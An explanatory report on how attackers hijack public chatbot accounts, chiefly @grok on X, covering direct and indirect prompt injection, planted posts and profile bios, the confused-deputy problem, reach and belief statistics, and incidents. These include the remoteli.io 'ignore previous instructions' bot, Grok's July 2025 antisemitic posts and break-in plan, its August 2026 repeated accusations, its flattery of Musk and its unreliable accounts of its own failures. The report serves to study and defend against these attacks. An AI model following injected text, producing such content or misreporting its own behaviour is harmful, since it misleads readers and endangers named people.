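# How attackers use popular public AI chatbot accounts

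## How a public chatbot account works and where outsiders can influence it

A public chatbot account is a social media account through which a language model publicly answers users who tag it. A language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text from huge amounts of existing text. Tagging an account means writing its name in a post so that the platform notifies it. The best-known example of a public chatbot account is @grok on X, formerly Twitter. Whoever runs such an account is its operator. @grok's operator is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which now trades as SpaceXSI, short for SpaceX Super Intelligence.

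In a private chat, only the person who asks the question reads the chatbot's answer. On X, a stranger can ask the question, and the answer appears under the chatbot's name, where other people read it. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026), a study of 169,137 exchanges with the Grok account, calls X "a structurally distinct case" for this reason. Hijacking such an account means getting it to post or trigger something for an attacker who does not control it. Attackers do this because they can choose words that will appear under a name other people trust.

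### What happens when someone tags @grok

@grok began answering tags on 7 March 2025. heise online's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X* described the feature that day. It reported that the chatbot told users they could continue a public conversation without tagging it again, but when heise tried this, it got no second reply. A chatbot's account of its own workings is poor evidence, and this also applies to @grok's explanations of its own misbehaviour, discussed later. King of Computer Media, a Taiwanese technology site, quoted an early post in which the X user Nima Owji promised answers "within seconds".

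Users usually call on @grok by tagging it in a reply to a post, for example to ask whether a bridge has really collapsed as the post claims. In the sample that Bobek and colleagues drew from the spring of 2025, 79.8% of requests were replies inside an existing thread, so the chatbot was mostly responding to conversations that other people had started. According to Roboin's *Grok not replying on X?* (2026), @grok cannot see or answer posts from protected accounts because it is technically a normal X account that does not follow ordinary users. X also puts a Grok button on each post, but *Grok in the Wild*, by Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, notes that the button opens a chat on the user's own screen, so other people don't see the explanation it gives.

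Next the system gathers the context, meaning all the text and media that the model receives for one reply. This includes the user's question and the bridge post, and can also include the rest of the thread, the profiles of the people involved, attached pictures and search results. According to X's help page, Grok can search public posts and the web in real time when it answers a query, and X may share a user's public profile, posts, engagement and interests with xAI to personalise the answers. King of Computer Media saw a small example of this at launch, when a question about the database language SQL produced a reply based on IBM's website. Nearly all of this material comes from people outside xAI, and the person asking about the bridge has probably not read most of it.

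The model then writes its answer under a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the operator that comes with every request. xAI put its prompts online in May 2025. The company, now called SpaceXAI on its page on the code-sharing site GitHub, still lists a public repository of prompts for "the `@grok` bot on X". Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版,Chat、Search、DeepSearch 全功能通通带回家!* (2025), a repost on a Chinese developers' site, contains the full English text of the May 2025 version.

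That text is short, and its layout matters more than its wording. The opening lines identify the model as Grok, replying to a user on X with an analysis of the post to work from. Next is a heading for the user's query, followed by a blank slot that the software fills with whatever the user wrote. A heading for the post analysis follows, with another blank slot for material prepared in an earlier step. The rules after that require the model to answer in the user's language, stay within 750 characters, express any uncertainty, and avoid mentioning that it is replying to the post. The model must also treat the analysis as "a first-pass internet search" and not as its own beliefs. The last rule is to output only the final response.

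In May 2025, the prompt for Grok's public account put a stranger's words in the middle of the operator's own instructions, with a heading on either side. The prompt does not specify what information the earlier step could use. The prompt for Grok's private chat assistant, published in the same batch, mentions tools for analysing user profiles, posts and their links, images and PDFs, so the earlier step may have had similar tools. xAI has since rewritten these prompts, and the current layout may differ.

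Finally, the software posts the reply. According to *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), it appears beneath the question, typically within seconds, which leaves no time for an employee to read it first. Mei and colleagues counted requests and replies from August to November 2025 and found that @grok answered about 62% of requests, so an attacker may get no reply but can easily ask again.

Like any other public post, the reply can appear in people's feeds and in search engines, though most replies find few readers. Other programs can read it too, including some automated accounts that treat posts as commands and act on them. Grok can also find it later, since Grok searches public posts. But when Mei and colleagues rechecked their sample after 48 hours, 15% of the replies were missing, and a spot check showed that in most of those cases the user's tagging post was gone too. Anyone reconstructing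 an attack from the public record may therefore find neither the tagging post nor the reply.

### Who can tag it, and which other accounts work this way

The rules on who can get an answer from Grok have changed several times. heise online mentioned only a few restrictions at the launch. Mei and colleagues report that the account opened to all users in early August 2025, with tighter limits for those who did not pay. Fortune (2026) reported that xAI restricted image requests to paying subscribers in January 2026, after people had used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children. The same restriction applied to text replies from 12 March. According to Pluboard's *X puts ‘Ask Grok’ AI replies behind paywall for premium users* (2026), free users who tagged the account that day received a notice telling them to subscribe, although they could still use Grok privately. Futurism's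 *Chopping Grok* described the same change.

X seems to have relaxed the paywall by October 2026. Wack and Warren write that X currently limits replies to Premium subscribers "at times of high demand", which implies that free users get answers at other times. *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026), SpaceXSI's October announcement of new plans, does not mention tagging. It seems most likely that anyone with a public X account can tag @grok and that paying improves the odds of a reply.

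The paywall is a weak security measure. The cheapest tier that included tagging cost about $8 a month in March, which is little to an attacker who hopes to make money from a single reply. Fortune notes that subscribers with card details on file are in theory easier to identify, but this probably deters pranksters more than professional thieves, who can use someone else's card.

At least one other chatbot account, AskPerplexity, also replies to users who tag it on X. It is run by the AI search company Perplexity, and King of Computer Media's *Not just Grok! Ask Perplexity, an AI search service supporting Chinese conversations* (2025) presented it as a similar service four days after @grok's public debut. Bobek and colleagues had to remove replies by AskPerplexity and other automated accounts from their data on Grok. They put Meta AI on Instagram in a different class because people's exchanges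 with it stay private. A platform can therefore have a hugely popular chatbot without having a public chatbot account, which strangers can prompt to reply where other people can see.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection means placing text in a model's context so that the model follows it as an instruction, against the wishes of its operator or user. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on AI systems that can use tools, divides prompt injection into two forms by who the attacker is. In direct injection, the attacker is the person using the chatbot. In indirect injection, the attacker wrote or supplied outside material that the chatbot reads, and the person using the chatbot may be innocent.

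In the bridge example, the injection is direct if the user who tags @grok writes a question designed to override xAI's instructions. It is indirect if the user asks an honest question, but the author of the bridge post has hidden instructions in the post, a profile or a linked web page, and the question leads Grok to read them. Instructions can also be hidden in images. Chhabra and colleagues describe attacks that use visual patterns that a model treats as commands and a person may not notice. They expect the same to work in video, since a video is made up of still frames. On a social network the two forms of injection can overlap, because one person can write the poisoned post from one account and ask the innocent-looking question from another.

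A language model can't reliably ignore instructions from untrusted sources, because the operator's rules, the user's question and the text of a web page all reach it as a single sequence. It works out what should come next from the whole sequence. Ordinary software can often keep commands and data apart. A well-written database program, for example, sends its commands through one channel and the customer's data through another, so if a customer types a command into the "name" box, the program just stores it as a name. Developers do label the parts of a model's input and train the model to give the operator's part more weight. But this training only makes the model more likely to follow the operator, and an attacker can get around it by finding a wording for which it fails.

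Chhabra and colleagues observe that injected text can look just like legitimate instructions. They cite experiments in which attackers who adapted their methods to each of eight defences succeeded half the time. Those results are from 2025 or earlier and concern AI agents in general, so they don't show how often @grok's defences would fail today. They suggest, however, that an operator should not rely on a filter to keep working once someone has studied it.

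A further difficulty is that a public chatbot account is meant to follow strangers' instructions. If @grok ignored all instructions in posts, it could not do anything, because every legitimate request also arrives in a post. The model has to decide within seconds which requests to carry out, and xAI knows little about the people making them.

Computer security has had a name for this sort of problem since 1988, when the programmer Norm Hardy described a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. His example was a compiler, a program that translates code, on a computer that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write to the folder where it kept usage statistics, and the billing records were in the same folder. A customer who had no right to change those records told the compiler to save some output under the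 billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

@grok has the authority to post as @grok, and it uses that authority on behalf of strangers all day. Like the customer in Hardy's story, who stole no password, an attacker doesn't need to break in. They only need a request, or some text the account will read, that gets it to use its authority in their favour.

### Four routes to influence

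Someone who wants to control what the account posts can ask it to post something, plant material for it to read, steal the account, or change its system prompt. Only the last two require special access.

The simplest way for outsiders to influence the account is to ask it for something, which doesn't have to involve prompt injection. A user can make an ordinary request for a joke, a translation or an opinion, get a reply that looks bad or useful out of context, and share it as the chatbot's considered view. The user needs only a public X account and perhaps a subscription.

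Planting is slower, but the attacker never has to speak to the chatbot. They write a post, profile or web page and wait for someone's question to bring it into the chatbot's context. An accident in July 2025 shows how little this can take. xAI found that when users asked its model Grok 4 for its surname, the model had none, so it searched the internet and picked up a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted the company's explanation and its fix, a new instruction that answers must come from the model's own independent analysis. Nobody seems to have posted the meme to change Grok's answers, but an attacker could do this deliberately by targeting a question that people are likely to ask and that little else on the web answers. Planted posts may also influence later models, though more slowly, since public posts and exchanges with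 Grok may be used to train them, according to X's help page.

Stealing the account means obtaining the operator's password or some other way of logging in. The thief then writes the posts without the language model. Readers see a strange post under a familiar name, as they would after a hijack, but the remedies differ. Changing the password shuts out a thief but doesn't stop a user from getting the account to post the same words by asking.

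Changing the system prompt is the most powerful way to influence the chatbot, because the model receives the prompt with every request. Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) that such a change can quickly alter an AI's behaviour without a full model update. To change the prompt, an outsider would need to breach the operator's systems or have help from inside.

The operator's own edits still matter to outsiders because they determine how well asking and planting work. On 8 July 2025, @grok began posting antisemitic and extremist replies. According to The Decoder, xAI said that an outdated instruction had slipped into the prompt and led the bot to mirror the tone and context of users' posts, including extremist ones. Willison (2025) quotes a longer explanation, posted from @grok, that identified a few lines, including "Reply to the post just like a human, keep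 it engaging". According to that explanation, these lines made the chatbot prioritize matching the earlier posts in a thread over responding responsibly or refusing. While the lines were live, anyone could influence @grok's next reply by filling a thread with hateful posts, without access to xAI's systems.

Outsiders could not have predicted this from the prompts xAI had published. Willison searched the public repository's history for one of the sentences blamed in the explanation, about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and didn't find it. He attributed the omission to xAI updating the repository by hand, and urged the company to publish each new prompt there automatically when it goes live.

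## How many people the accounts reach and how far they are believed

An attacker gains little from a hijacked reply unless someone reads it and, for most purposes, believes it. Researchers have measured both readership and belief for @grok's ordinary replies. People send the account millions of requests, and its answers can change their minds, but hardly anyone sees a typical reply.

### What people ask for

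Bobek and colleagues collected their exchanges between 7 March and 28 May 2025, the account's first twelve weeks, and used a language model to sort the requests by purpose. General questions made up 36.6% of the requests, and requests to fact-check a claim made up 17.8%. Debates accounted for 12.5%, jokes and other playful requests for 9.9%, and harassment for 0.4%. These shares are approximate, because two research assistants who labelled 500 of the exchanges by hand often but not always chose the same category as the model.

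In the sample, 76.8% of people appear only once. Bobek and colleagues conclude that many people try the account but few use it intensively. They probably overstate this, because they sampled Grok's replies at random, and someone who tagged the account every week could easily appear in the sample just once.

The largest count of fact-checking requests is in *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), which looked for every English-language request to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. An early version counted almost 1.4 million, according to Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception. The February 2026 version counted 1,671,841. The newest version, from September 2026, has two more authors and is titled *Fact-checking using AI*. It counted 1,555,275, according to Wack and Warren, which is 7% below the February figure. On any of these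 counts, fact-checking is a common use of the Grok account. Indicator reports that "@grok is this true" was the most frequent message to Grok in its first six months.

In the February version, fact-checks made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two chatbots, less than half the share that Bobek and colleagues found for Grok. The two teams covered different months and languages and recognised requests differently, which probably explains much of the gap. The February figures also imply about 22 million interactions with the two accounts.

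People kept asking Grok to check claims after the launch. In January and February 2026, Wack and Warren took a 10% random sample of replies that tagged Grok and contained one of four phrases, such as "is this true". They got 47,899 requests, which implies about 8,000 a day with those phrases alone. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Who gets Grokked the most?*, put the number of people asking Grok for fact-checks at tens of thousands a day. The language model that Wack and Warren used to code the requests classed 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no real question, since some users tag the chatbot to mock whoever wrote the post.

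### How many people see a reply

X counts an impression each time a post appears on someone's screen. The median Grok reply in the sample from Bobek and colleagues had 44 impressions and no likes, reposts or replies. Some of those impressions presumably came from the person who had asked. Bobek and colleagues attribute the low reach to the replies' position, since most sit deep in existing threads where casual readers rarely look. Slowness does not explain it, because the median reply arrived 2.68 minutes after the request. By early 2026 Wack and Warren measured a median of 59 seconds.

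A median doesn't show how widely the most popular replies were seen. Bobek and colleagues plot the full distribution of impressions but quote no figures for its upper end. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence from likes. It covers 1.1 million posts from threads involving Grok between March and early October 2025, in which Grok's posts averaged 38.8 likes. If at least half of Grok's posts had no likes, as in the other sample, the rest must have averaged at least 77.6. Many of those probably had only a few, so a small number of replies must have had a great many.

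The two collections aren't equivalent, though, because Migliarini and colleagues dropped threads with fewer than two posts and don't describe their data as a random sample. The gap between the mean and the median is good evidence that some Grok replies reach large audiences, but we can't tell from it how many do or how large those audiences are.

Even so, people engaged less with Grok than with one another. Human replies in the same collection averaged 54.5 likes. Comparing posts within the same conversation, Migliarini and colleagues estimated that Grok's posts got 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than those by humans. Quote posts, in which a user republishes a post to their own followers with a comment, may be an exception. Grok averaged 0.68 of these per post and humans 0.55, though the margins of error overlap. Quoting can spread an answer from a thread that few people would otherwise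 have opened.

Data from the launch months don't show how far the account reaches now. Bobek and colleagues acknowledge that they may have caught people experimenting with something new. Their data end before the account opened to all users in August 2025 and well before the paywall of March 2026, so the people asking today may be quite different. They also left out exchanges whose request or reply they could not retrieve, for example because someone had deleted it, and an attacker has good reason to delete a tagging post. Finally, the impressions on a reply don't include views of screenshots, so a reply could still show 44 impressions after a screenshot of it went viral.

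### How often the answers are right

The best evidence on accuracy comes from comparing Grok's verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers. In the February version of the paper by Renault and colleagues, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers on 54.5% of ratings for a sample of 100 posts, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time, a statistically significant difference. The September version, as Wack and Warren describe it, uses 188 posts and three hired fact-checkers, who rated each post as true, false or uncertain. Grok's agreement rose to 57.9% and agreement among the fact-checkers fell to 59.3%, which narrowed the gap from 9.5 percentage points to 1.4.

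The gap between how often professionals agreed with each other and how often Grok agreed with them shrank from 9.5 percentage points to 1.4, and more than half of the change came from the professionals agreeing less with each other. In the newer figures, Grok matches a professional about as often as another professional does. That is a low standard, because the professionals disagreed on about four ratings in ten. The result covers only Grok 3, which xAI has since replaced, and only posts that both Grok and Perplexity had answered.

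Other comparisons give higher or lower figures depending on the standard they use. Wack and Warren had Perplexity's model judge a sample of the posts independently. Where it could reach a verdict, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. They caution that this overstates accuracy wherever the two models make the same mistake. Glauser (2026) reports a less favorable result in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, taken from the first version of the paper by Renault and colleagues, which used X's Community Notes as the standard. In that system, volunteers write corrections and X displays those that raters with differing views find helpful. Grok and Perplexity rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts that Community Notes had marked as misleading.

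Grok does worst with breaking news, when there is little reliable text for it to find. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts from the first days of the war and found inaccurate and contradictory verifications. Mantzarlis lists later failures, including confident falsehoods about the Bondi Beach attack and US strikes on Iran. He still thinks Grok's assessments may be right more often than wrong overall, but advises against relying on any single one during a fast-moving story.

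A chatbot's answers can also change when someone publishes a correction. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact asked several chatbots about claims before and after publishing articles on those claims. After an article on AI-generated pictures of the Earth, Grok and one of Google's Gemini models used Full Fact's work to answer correctly, while two other Gemini models still gave wrong information. Planted falsehoods can get into a chatbot's answers in the same way.

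Grok's accuracy matters to a hijacker mainly because it builds the account's reputation. A user who has had ten sound answers from the account has some reason to believe the eleventh, even if it comes from an attacker. An unsupported claim in a hijacked reply would also look much like the account's usual output. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of Grok's answers linked to or named a source, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 9.8% gave a verdict with no evidence.

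### How far readers believe them

Renault and colleagues tested belief in a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 people in the United States. They showed participants fact-checks by language models and measured how accurate the participants' beliefs were. The fact-checks moved beliefs towards the verdict, an effect Renault and colleagues describe as comparable in size to that in studies of professional fact-checking. Glauser describes a study of more than 14,000 people in which professional fact-checkers' warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by nearly 28%. That study tested labels on headlines, not replies in a thread, so the percentage can't be assumed to apply to Grok.

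When participants learned that a fact-check came from Grok, their responses split along party lines, which did not happen with Perplexity. Rand added in an online summary of the results that trust in Grok is highly polarised and that Republicans were 59% more likely to use it. Republicans therefore probably gave Grok's name more weight than Democrats did. The name is always visible on X, so a hijacked reply will persuade some audiences much better than others, and an attacker can choose which audience to show it to.

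People are also willing to believe AI systems other than Grok. Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* describes an experiment in which 291 US residents saw headlines in simulated social media posts, some labeled as fact-checked by AI and others as fact-checked by humans. Participants tended to trust AI and human fact-checkers equally.

These experiments mostly concern fact-checks meant to be accurate, while an attacker wants people to believe something false or at least self-serving. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested that case more directly. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that researchers had told to argue either for or against it. The model could raise belief substantially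 as well as lower it. The people it misled rated it as more informative than those it corrected did, and they also reported greater trust in AI.

Later corrections reversed the effect, and an instruction to give only accurate information greatly weakened it. GPT-5.2, one of the models, almost always refused to promote the theories. The false arguments also had little influence on the mock social media posts that participants wrote afterwards, so people who came to believe a theory did not necessarily pass it on. The experiments show that chatbots can persuade people of false claims, but a single hijacked reply would probably persuade fewer of them, because a conversation gives a model several chances to answer doubts, whereas someone scrolling past @grok sees one short reply.

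People may also be less inclined to attack someone who uses Grok to correct a false claim. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 100 replies that corrected false claims on five subjects, including vaccines and election fraud. Half were in the user's own words and half relied on Grok. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 human corrections (72%) had drawn at least one personal attack on the user, while none of the Grok corrections had.

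The study's design probably exaggerates this contrast. Caramancion observed people who had chosen their own method, so those who called on Grok may have been more polite or may have picked calmer threads. His Grok category also included users who only asked whether a claim was true, which gives less offence than telling someone they are wrong. He counted only corrections that received at least one reply, and because Grok often replies when tagged, some Grok corrections may have qualified without any human response. Even taken at face value, zero attacks in 50 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. People who don't insult the person correcting them may also still reject the correction.

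Some users also seem to treat Grok as a replacement for other checks. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used data from the three months before Grok's launch to project how Community Notes would have developed without it. In the three months after the launch, the numbers of contributors, note requests, notes written and ratings were all lower than projected. Other changes on X could have contributed, and three months is a short baseline. If the effect is real, Grok is drawing people away from Community Notes, whose volunteers might otherwise correct its errors.

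### What changes when an attacker chooses the place

The median of 44 impressions is for replies to people who mostly wanted an answer for themselves and had no particular reason to care whether anyone else saw it. Attackers want others to see the reply, and they can choose the post, the time and the audience, so the median does not show that hijacked replies are harmless.

A popular post also does not guarantee an audience for Grok's reply. Ordinary users often tag Grok under very popular posts, yet the typical reply is obscure. In the data from Bobek and colleagues, the posts that people asked about averaged 956,701 impressions if they had no Community Note and almost 6.9 million if they had one. A few enormous posts pull these averages up, but Wack and Warren found a similar pattern in 2026. When they divided the posts that people had questioned into five equal groups by likes, the middle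 group had a median of 4,394 likes.

An example shows how both can be true. Suppose a post has 500,000 views and 1% of viewers, or 5,000 people, open the replies. The 1% is an assumption, as are the table's figures for the share of those people who reach Grok's answer.

| Position of Grok's answer | Share of the 5,000 who see it | Views | Compared with the median of 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the top of the replies | All | 5,000 | About 114 times |
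| Some way down | 1 in 10 | 500 | About 11 times |
| Buried among hundreds of others | 1 in 100 | 50 | About the same |

With these assumptions, an answer at the top of the replies gets more than a hundred times the median audience, while one far down the same thread gets no more than the median. If 5% of viewers opened the replies instead of 1%, every figure in the views column would be five times as large, but the ratios between the rows would stay the same. To reach a large audience, an attacker needs a prominent place in the thread as well as a popular post.

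Many replies that tag a chatbot can compete for attention under a single post. Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* counted 434 replies tagging Grok under one post by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, about the June 2025 protests in Los Angeles. A late reply would have had little chance of being noticed.

An attacker can get more views for an answer in several ways. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, users tagged Grok a median of 5.18 hours after a thread began, when many readers had presumably moved on. An attacker watching a large account could tag Grok as soon as the account posts and have an answer about a minute later. An attacker can also write the original post, so that the answer competes with few other replies, and then pay to promote it. Scammers have done this with posts carrying hidden links. If the answer still gets few views, the attacker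 can share it in a screenshot or a quote post to reach people who never opened the thread.

An attacker also loses little when an attempt fails, so a persistent one cares more about the best result of many attempts than about the median. If only one hijacked reply in a hundred found a large audience, and each attempt were independent, an attacker who hijacked a hundred replies would have a 63% chance of at least one success. In practice, X might suspend the attacker's account or xAI might fix the weakness before then.

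How many readers an attacker needs also depends on the goal. Changing public opinion about an election would take a great many, and there is little evidence that one hijacked reply could do it. Stealing from people takes far fewer. If 5,000 people saw a malicious link and one in 500 followed it, the attacker would have ten potential victims. Raising the price of a crypto token may take only a few buyers, and an attack on another program may need no human readers.

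Readers are unlikely to see a correction in time. In Wack and Warren's data, the median Community Note on a top-level post appeared 7.3 hours after users first asked Grok to check the post. Top-level posts get most of the volunteers' attention, but a hijacked answer from @grok is normally a reply. Of the 5,384 replies that users had asked Grok to check, only one displayed a note.

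## How one user gets the account to repeat harmful text

The simplest way to hijack a public chatbot account is to give it harmful text and get it to post that text, or something similar, under its own name. The attacker can put the text in the request, in earlier posts in the thread, or in a user profile.

### Text in the request

In September 2022 remoteli.io, a website listing remote jobs, had a Twitter bot running on OpenAI's GPT-3 that replied to tweets about remote work with cheerful comments on its benefits. Users found that if they mentioned remote work and then told the bot to ignore its earlier instructions, it would often do whatever they asked next. They got it to accept responsibility for the 1986 Challenger disaster and to threaten to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. Hundreds of people tried the trick as word spread, and the bot soon went offline. Users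 had goaded Microsoft's chatbot Tay into posting abuse in 2016, but remoteli.io's bot was one of the first to be manipulated with the technique that Simon Willison had named "prompt injection" days earlier.

Nobody took the bot's confession seriously, because the claims were absurd and anyone who opened the thread could see the user's instructions just above the reply. The visible instructions are a drawback for an attacker who wants people to believe the text. Operators can also screen such requests fairly easily, because the harmful words and the order to post them arrive in the same message.

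A user can also give the chatbot a target and an idea and leave it to write the details. In July 2025, someone asked Grok for a "plan" to break into the home of Will Stancil, a political commentator. According to TheWrap's *X User Threatens to Sue Elon Musk*, Grok publicly replied with hypothetical steps for breaking in and sexually assaulting him.

### Text in the thread

The reply about Stancil came during @grok's worst known breakdown, when the posts around a request could affect the chatbot's reply as much as the request itself. xAI had changed the chatbot's instructions at least twice in the days before.

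In the first change, made publicly by 6 July, xAI told Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. The wording on GitHub was that Grok should not "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. xAI also told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported complaints about these instructions on the morning of 8 July.

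By then the second change was live, and outsiders did not know about it. xAI's *groks instructies* (2025), a copy of the company's statement on a Dutch-language site, dates it to about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. An update to the software that prepares @grok's input had mistakenly added a block of old instructions. xAI switched off the account's replies at 3:13 p.m. the next day, about 16 hours later.

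In those hours Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted a rhyme about Jewish conspirators. One exchange concerned an alleged activist who had supposedly celebrated the deaths of white children in the Texas floods. A user asked how to deal with such behaviour, and Grok recommended Hitler, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames "user prompts" for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts*. Grok also responded approvingly to users' antisemitic memes and Hitler emojis.

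xAI looked for the cause with ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the behaviour changes. Besides the lines about offending the politically correct and replying like a human, it blamed one that read "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The line about replying like a human also told Grok not to repeat information already in the original post. Together these lines would make a hateful thread especially risky. A model that must match the tone of a post but may not repeat its content has to come up with something new in the same vein.

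xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model. That can explain why the posts began when they did, but the three lines contain nothing about Hitler or Jewish surnames. The model must have got that material from its training or from what users had posted. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he was not surprised by the toxic output, since developers first train such models on unfiltered online data. He thought the changes to Grok had encouraged it to reproduce that material, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). PolitiFact likewise concluded that Grok's training, its instructions and the material it gathers had probably all played a part.

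Much of the press coverage blamed the line about politically incorrect claims in Grok's public prompt, which xAI removed on the evening of 8 July. xAI didn't list that line among the causes, and it soon put a stricter version back. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, the new version required empirical evidence and ruled out anecdotes. Restoring the line suggests that xAI thought something else was the cause. However, outsiders could not repeat xAI's ablations, so the finding depends on the company's own account.

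### The court orders in Turkey

In Turkey, Grok answered users' questions about political and religious figures with vulgar insults, according to Bianet's *Turkish court orders ban on Grok over profane responses*. The Ankara chief prosecutor's office opened proceedings on its own initiative over posts about President Erdoğan, the republic's founder Atatürk and the Prophet Muhammad. On 9 July, the city's 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace ordered some of Grok's posts blocked. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) calls this the first official censorship of Grok by any country, and Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) describes it as Turkey's first ban on content from an AI tool.

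The order was narrower than some headlines implied. Yaman Akdeniz, a cyber law expert at Istanbul Bilgi University, said the authorities had based it on about 50 posts. Newswav's *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdoğan, religious values* reports that the transport and infrastructure minister said Turkey had not banned Grok entirely but would if necessary.

A later order, on grounds of national security and public order, covered the whole @grok account. Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok's X account* reported that X had not enforced it and that the July order had not taken effect either. Despite its headline, bne IntelliNews' *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account* also describes the later order as "yet-to-be-applied". The orders are well documented, but it is doubtful how much they changed what people in Turkey could see.

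The faulty update probably caused the Turkish insults, but this is unproven. The timing fits, and Bianet mentions reports that a recent update had loosened Grok's safety filters. However, xAI did not mention Turkey in its statement.

### Text in the profile

In August 2026, users got @grok to post harmful text that they had written in their own X profiles. Each profile includes a short bio, which the user can change at any time. Users put inflammatory statements in their bios and then asked Grok to repeat them, which it did publicly. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants 'ELON MUSK WATCHES CHILD PORN'* (2026), Grok's posts included the baseless accusation in the headline and a call for Musk's assassination in 2026, both in capital letters.

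IBTimes UK published this on Saturday 15 August and dated the posts to "this Tuesday", which would be 11 August. It described the messages as widely shared. The story had reached Ukraine by 14 August, when InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* ("Grok accused Elon Musk of paedophilia and called for him to be killed", 2026) summarised a report by Futurism. Further down, the InternetUA article explains that users had got the chatbot to repeat claims from their profiles. It is unclear how many people saw the original replies.

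Users then asked Grok why it had posted these things. Its replies attributed the posts to a "prompt-injection glitch" (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator*, 2026). InternetUA reports that Grok also described the accusation as a system error with no evidence behind it. The model generated these explanations, and xAI does not appear to have published its own findings.

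Grok has explained itself badly before. Asked about X's brief suspension of its account in August 2025, Grok said the reason was unclear because neither X nor xAI had made a statement, according to The Hill's *Grok account briefly suspended on X* (2025). It then repeated a claim from its own deleted posts that the suspension was over comments about Gaza. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations*, an article about an earlier unauthorised prompt change, warns that Grok is "not a reliable reporter" because language models are prone to making things up.

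"Prompt injection" is also a doubtful label for the August case, because the instruction came from the user, who asked Grok to repeat the profile. The planted text contained only the words to copy. Repeating text on request is the kind of thing Grok is supposed to do. Its mistake was to publish a call for murder without considering the content.

*Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* describes guardrails that flag suspicious instructions and stop the model from following them as developers' only recourse against prompt injection. Such a guardrail would have found little to flag in August, because the request was polite and the bio didn't need to contain any instructions to Grok. The harm became plain only in the finished reply. A rule xAI added after July 2025 would not obviously have helped either. It let Grok ignore a user's demands about format when a subjective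 political question was meant to force a partisan answer, but these users were asking for a reading.

Putting the text in a profile also hides its source better than putting it in the request. Someone who reads only the exchange sees a question about a bio and has to open the profile to check what the bio says. By then the user may have changed it. In principle, an attacker could also keep the text in one account's profile and ask about it from another account.

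### Whether users or the operator caused it

Musk's first explanation for Grok's July 2025 posts, on 9 July, was that it had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". He wrote that this was "being addressed". Three days later xAI apologised and blamed its own update. The two explanations are partly compatible, since the old instructions could have made Grok more compliant. But the operator controls how compliant a chatbot is, so even Musk's explanation leaves xAI with much of the responsibility.

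X had plenty of hateful threads before the 7 July update, and users had been trying to provoke Grok for months, but the flood of Nazi posts began within hours of the update. After deleting the added instructions, xAI ran simulations of the threads that had triggered the posts and confirmed that it had resolved the problem. Similar user posts produced different results when the operator's instructions changed, which is strong evidence that the operator's change was the main cause.

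Some of the posts are hard to blame on users' requests. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that Grok sometimes produced Nazi references without being prompted to. One possible reason, according to xAI's account, is that Grok was taking its tone from other posts in the thread, so the person who tagged it might have asked something harmless.

Users still made the problem worse. xAI said it switched off the replies "due to increased abusive usage", so people had evidently noticed the fault and were exploiting it. Whoever asked for a plan to attack Stancil also knew they were requesting harmful text.

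The test gives a less clear answer for August 2026. No report links those posts to a recent update. The users wrote every word of the accusation and the threat, so they are plainly to blame for the content. But only xAI could have stopped the account from posting it, and xAI had given Grok access to profiles and let it copy from them in public without a check that caught a call to kill a named person. The remoteli.io episode had made the risk public nearly four years earlier.

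The company has generally emphasized the user's role. In November 2025, Musk blamed "adversarial prompting" when Grok was ranking him "among the top 10 minds in history". PC Gamer's *Grok AI temporarily so sycophantic it claims Elon Musk is the best* describes how users could get Grok to flatter him on almost any subject. Flattery that broad is hard to attribute to clever wording alone, although users certainly went looking for absurd examples.

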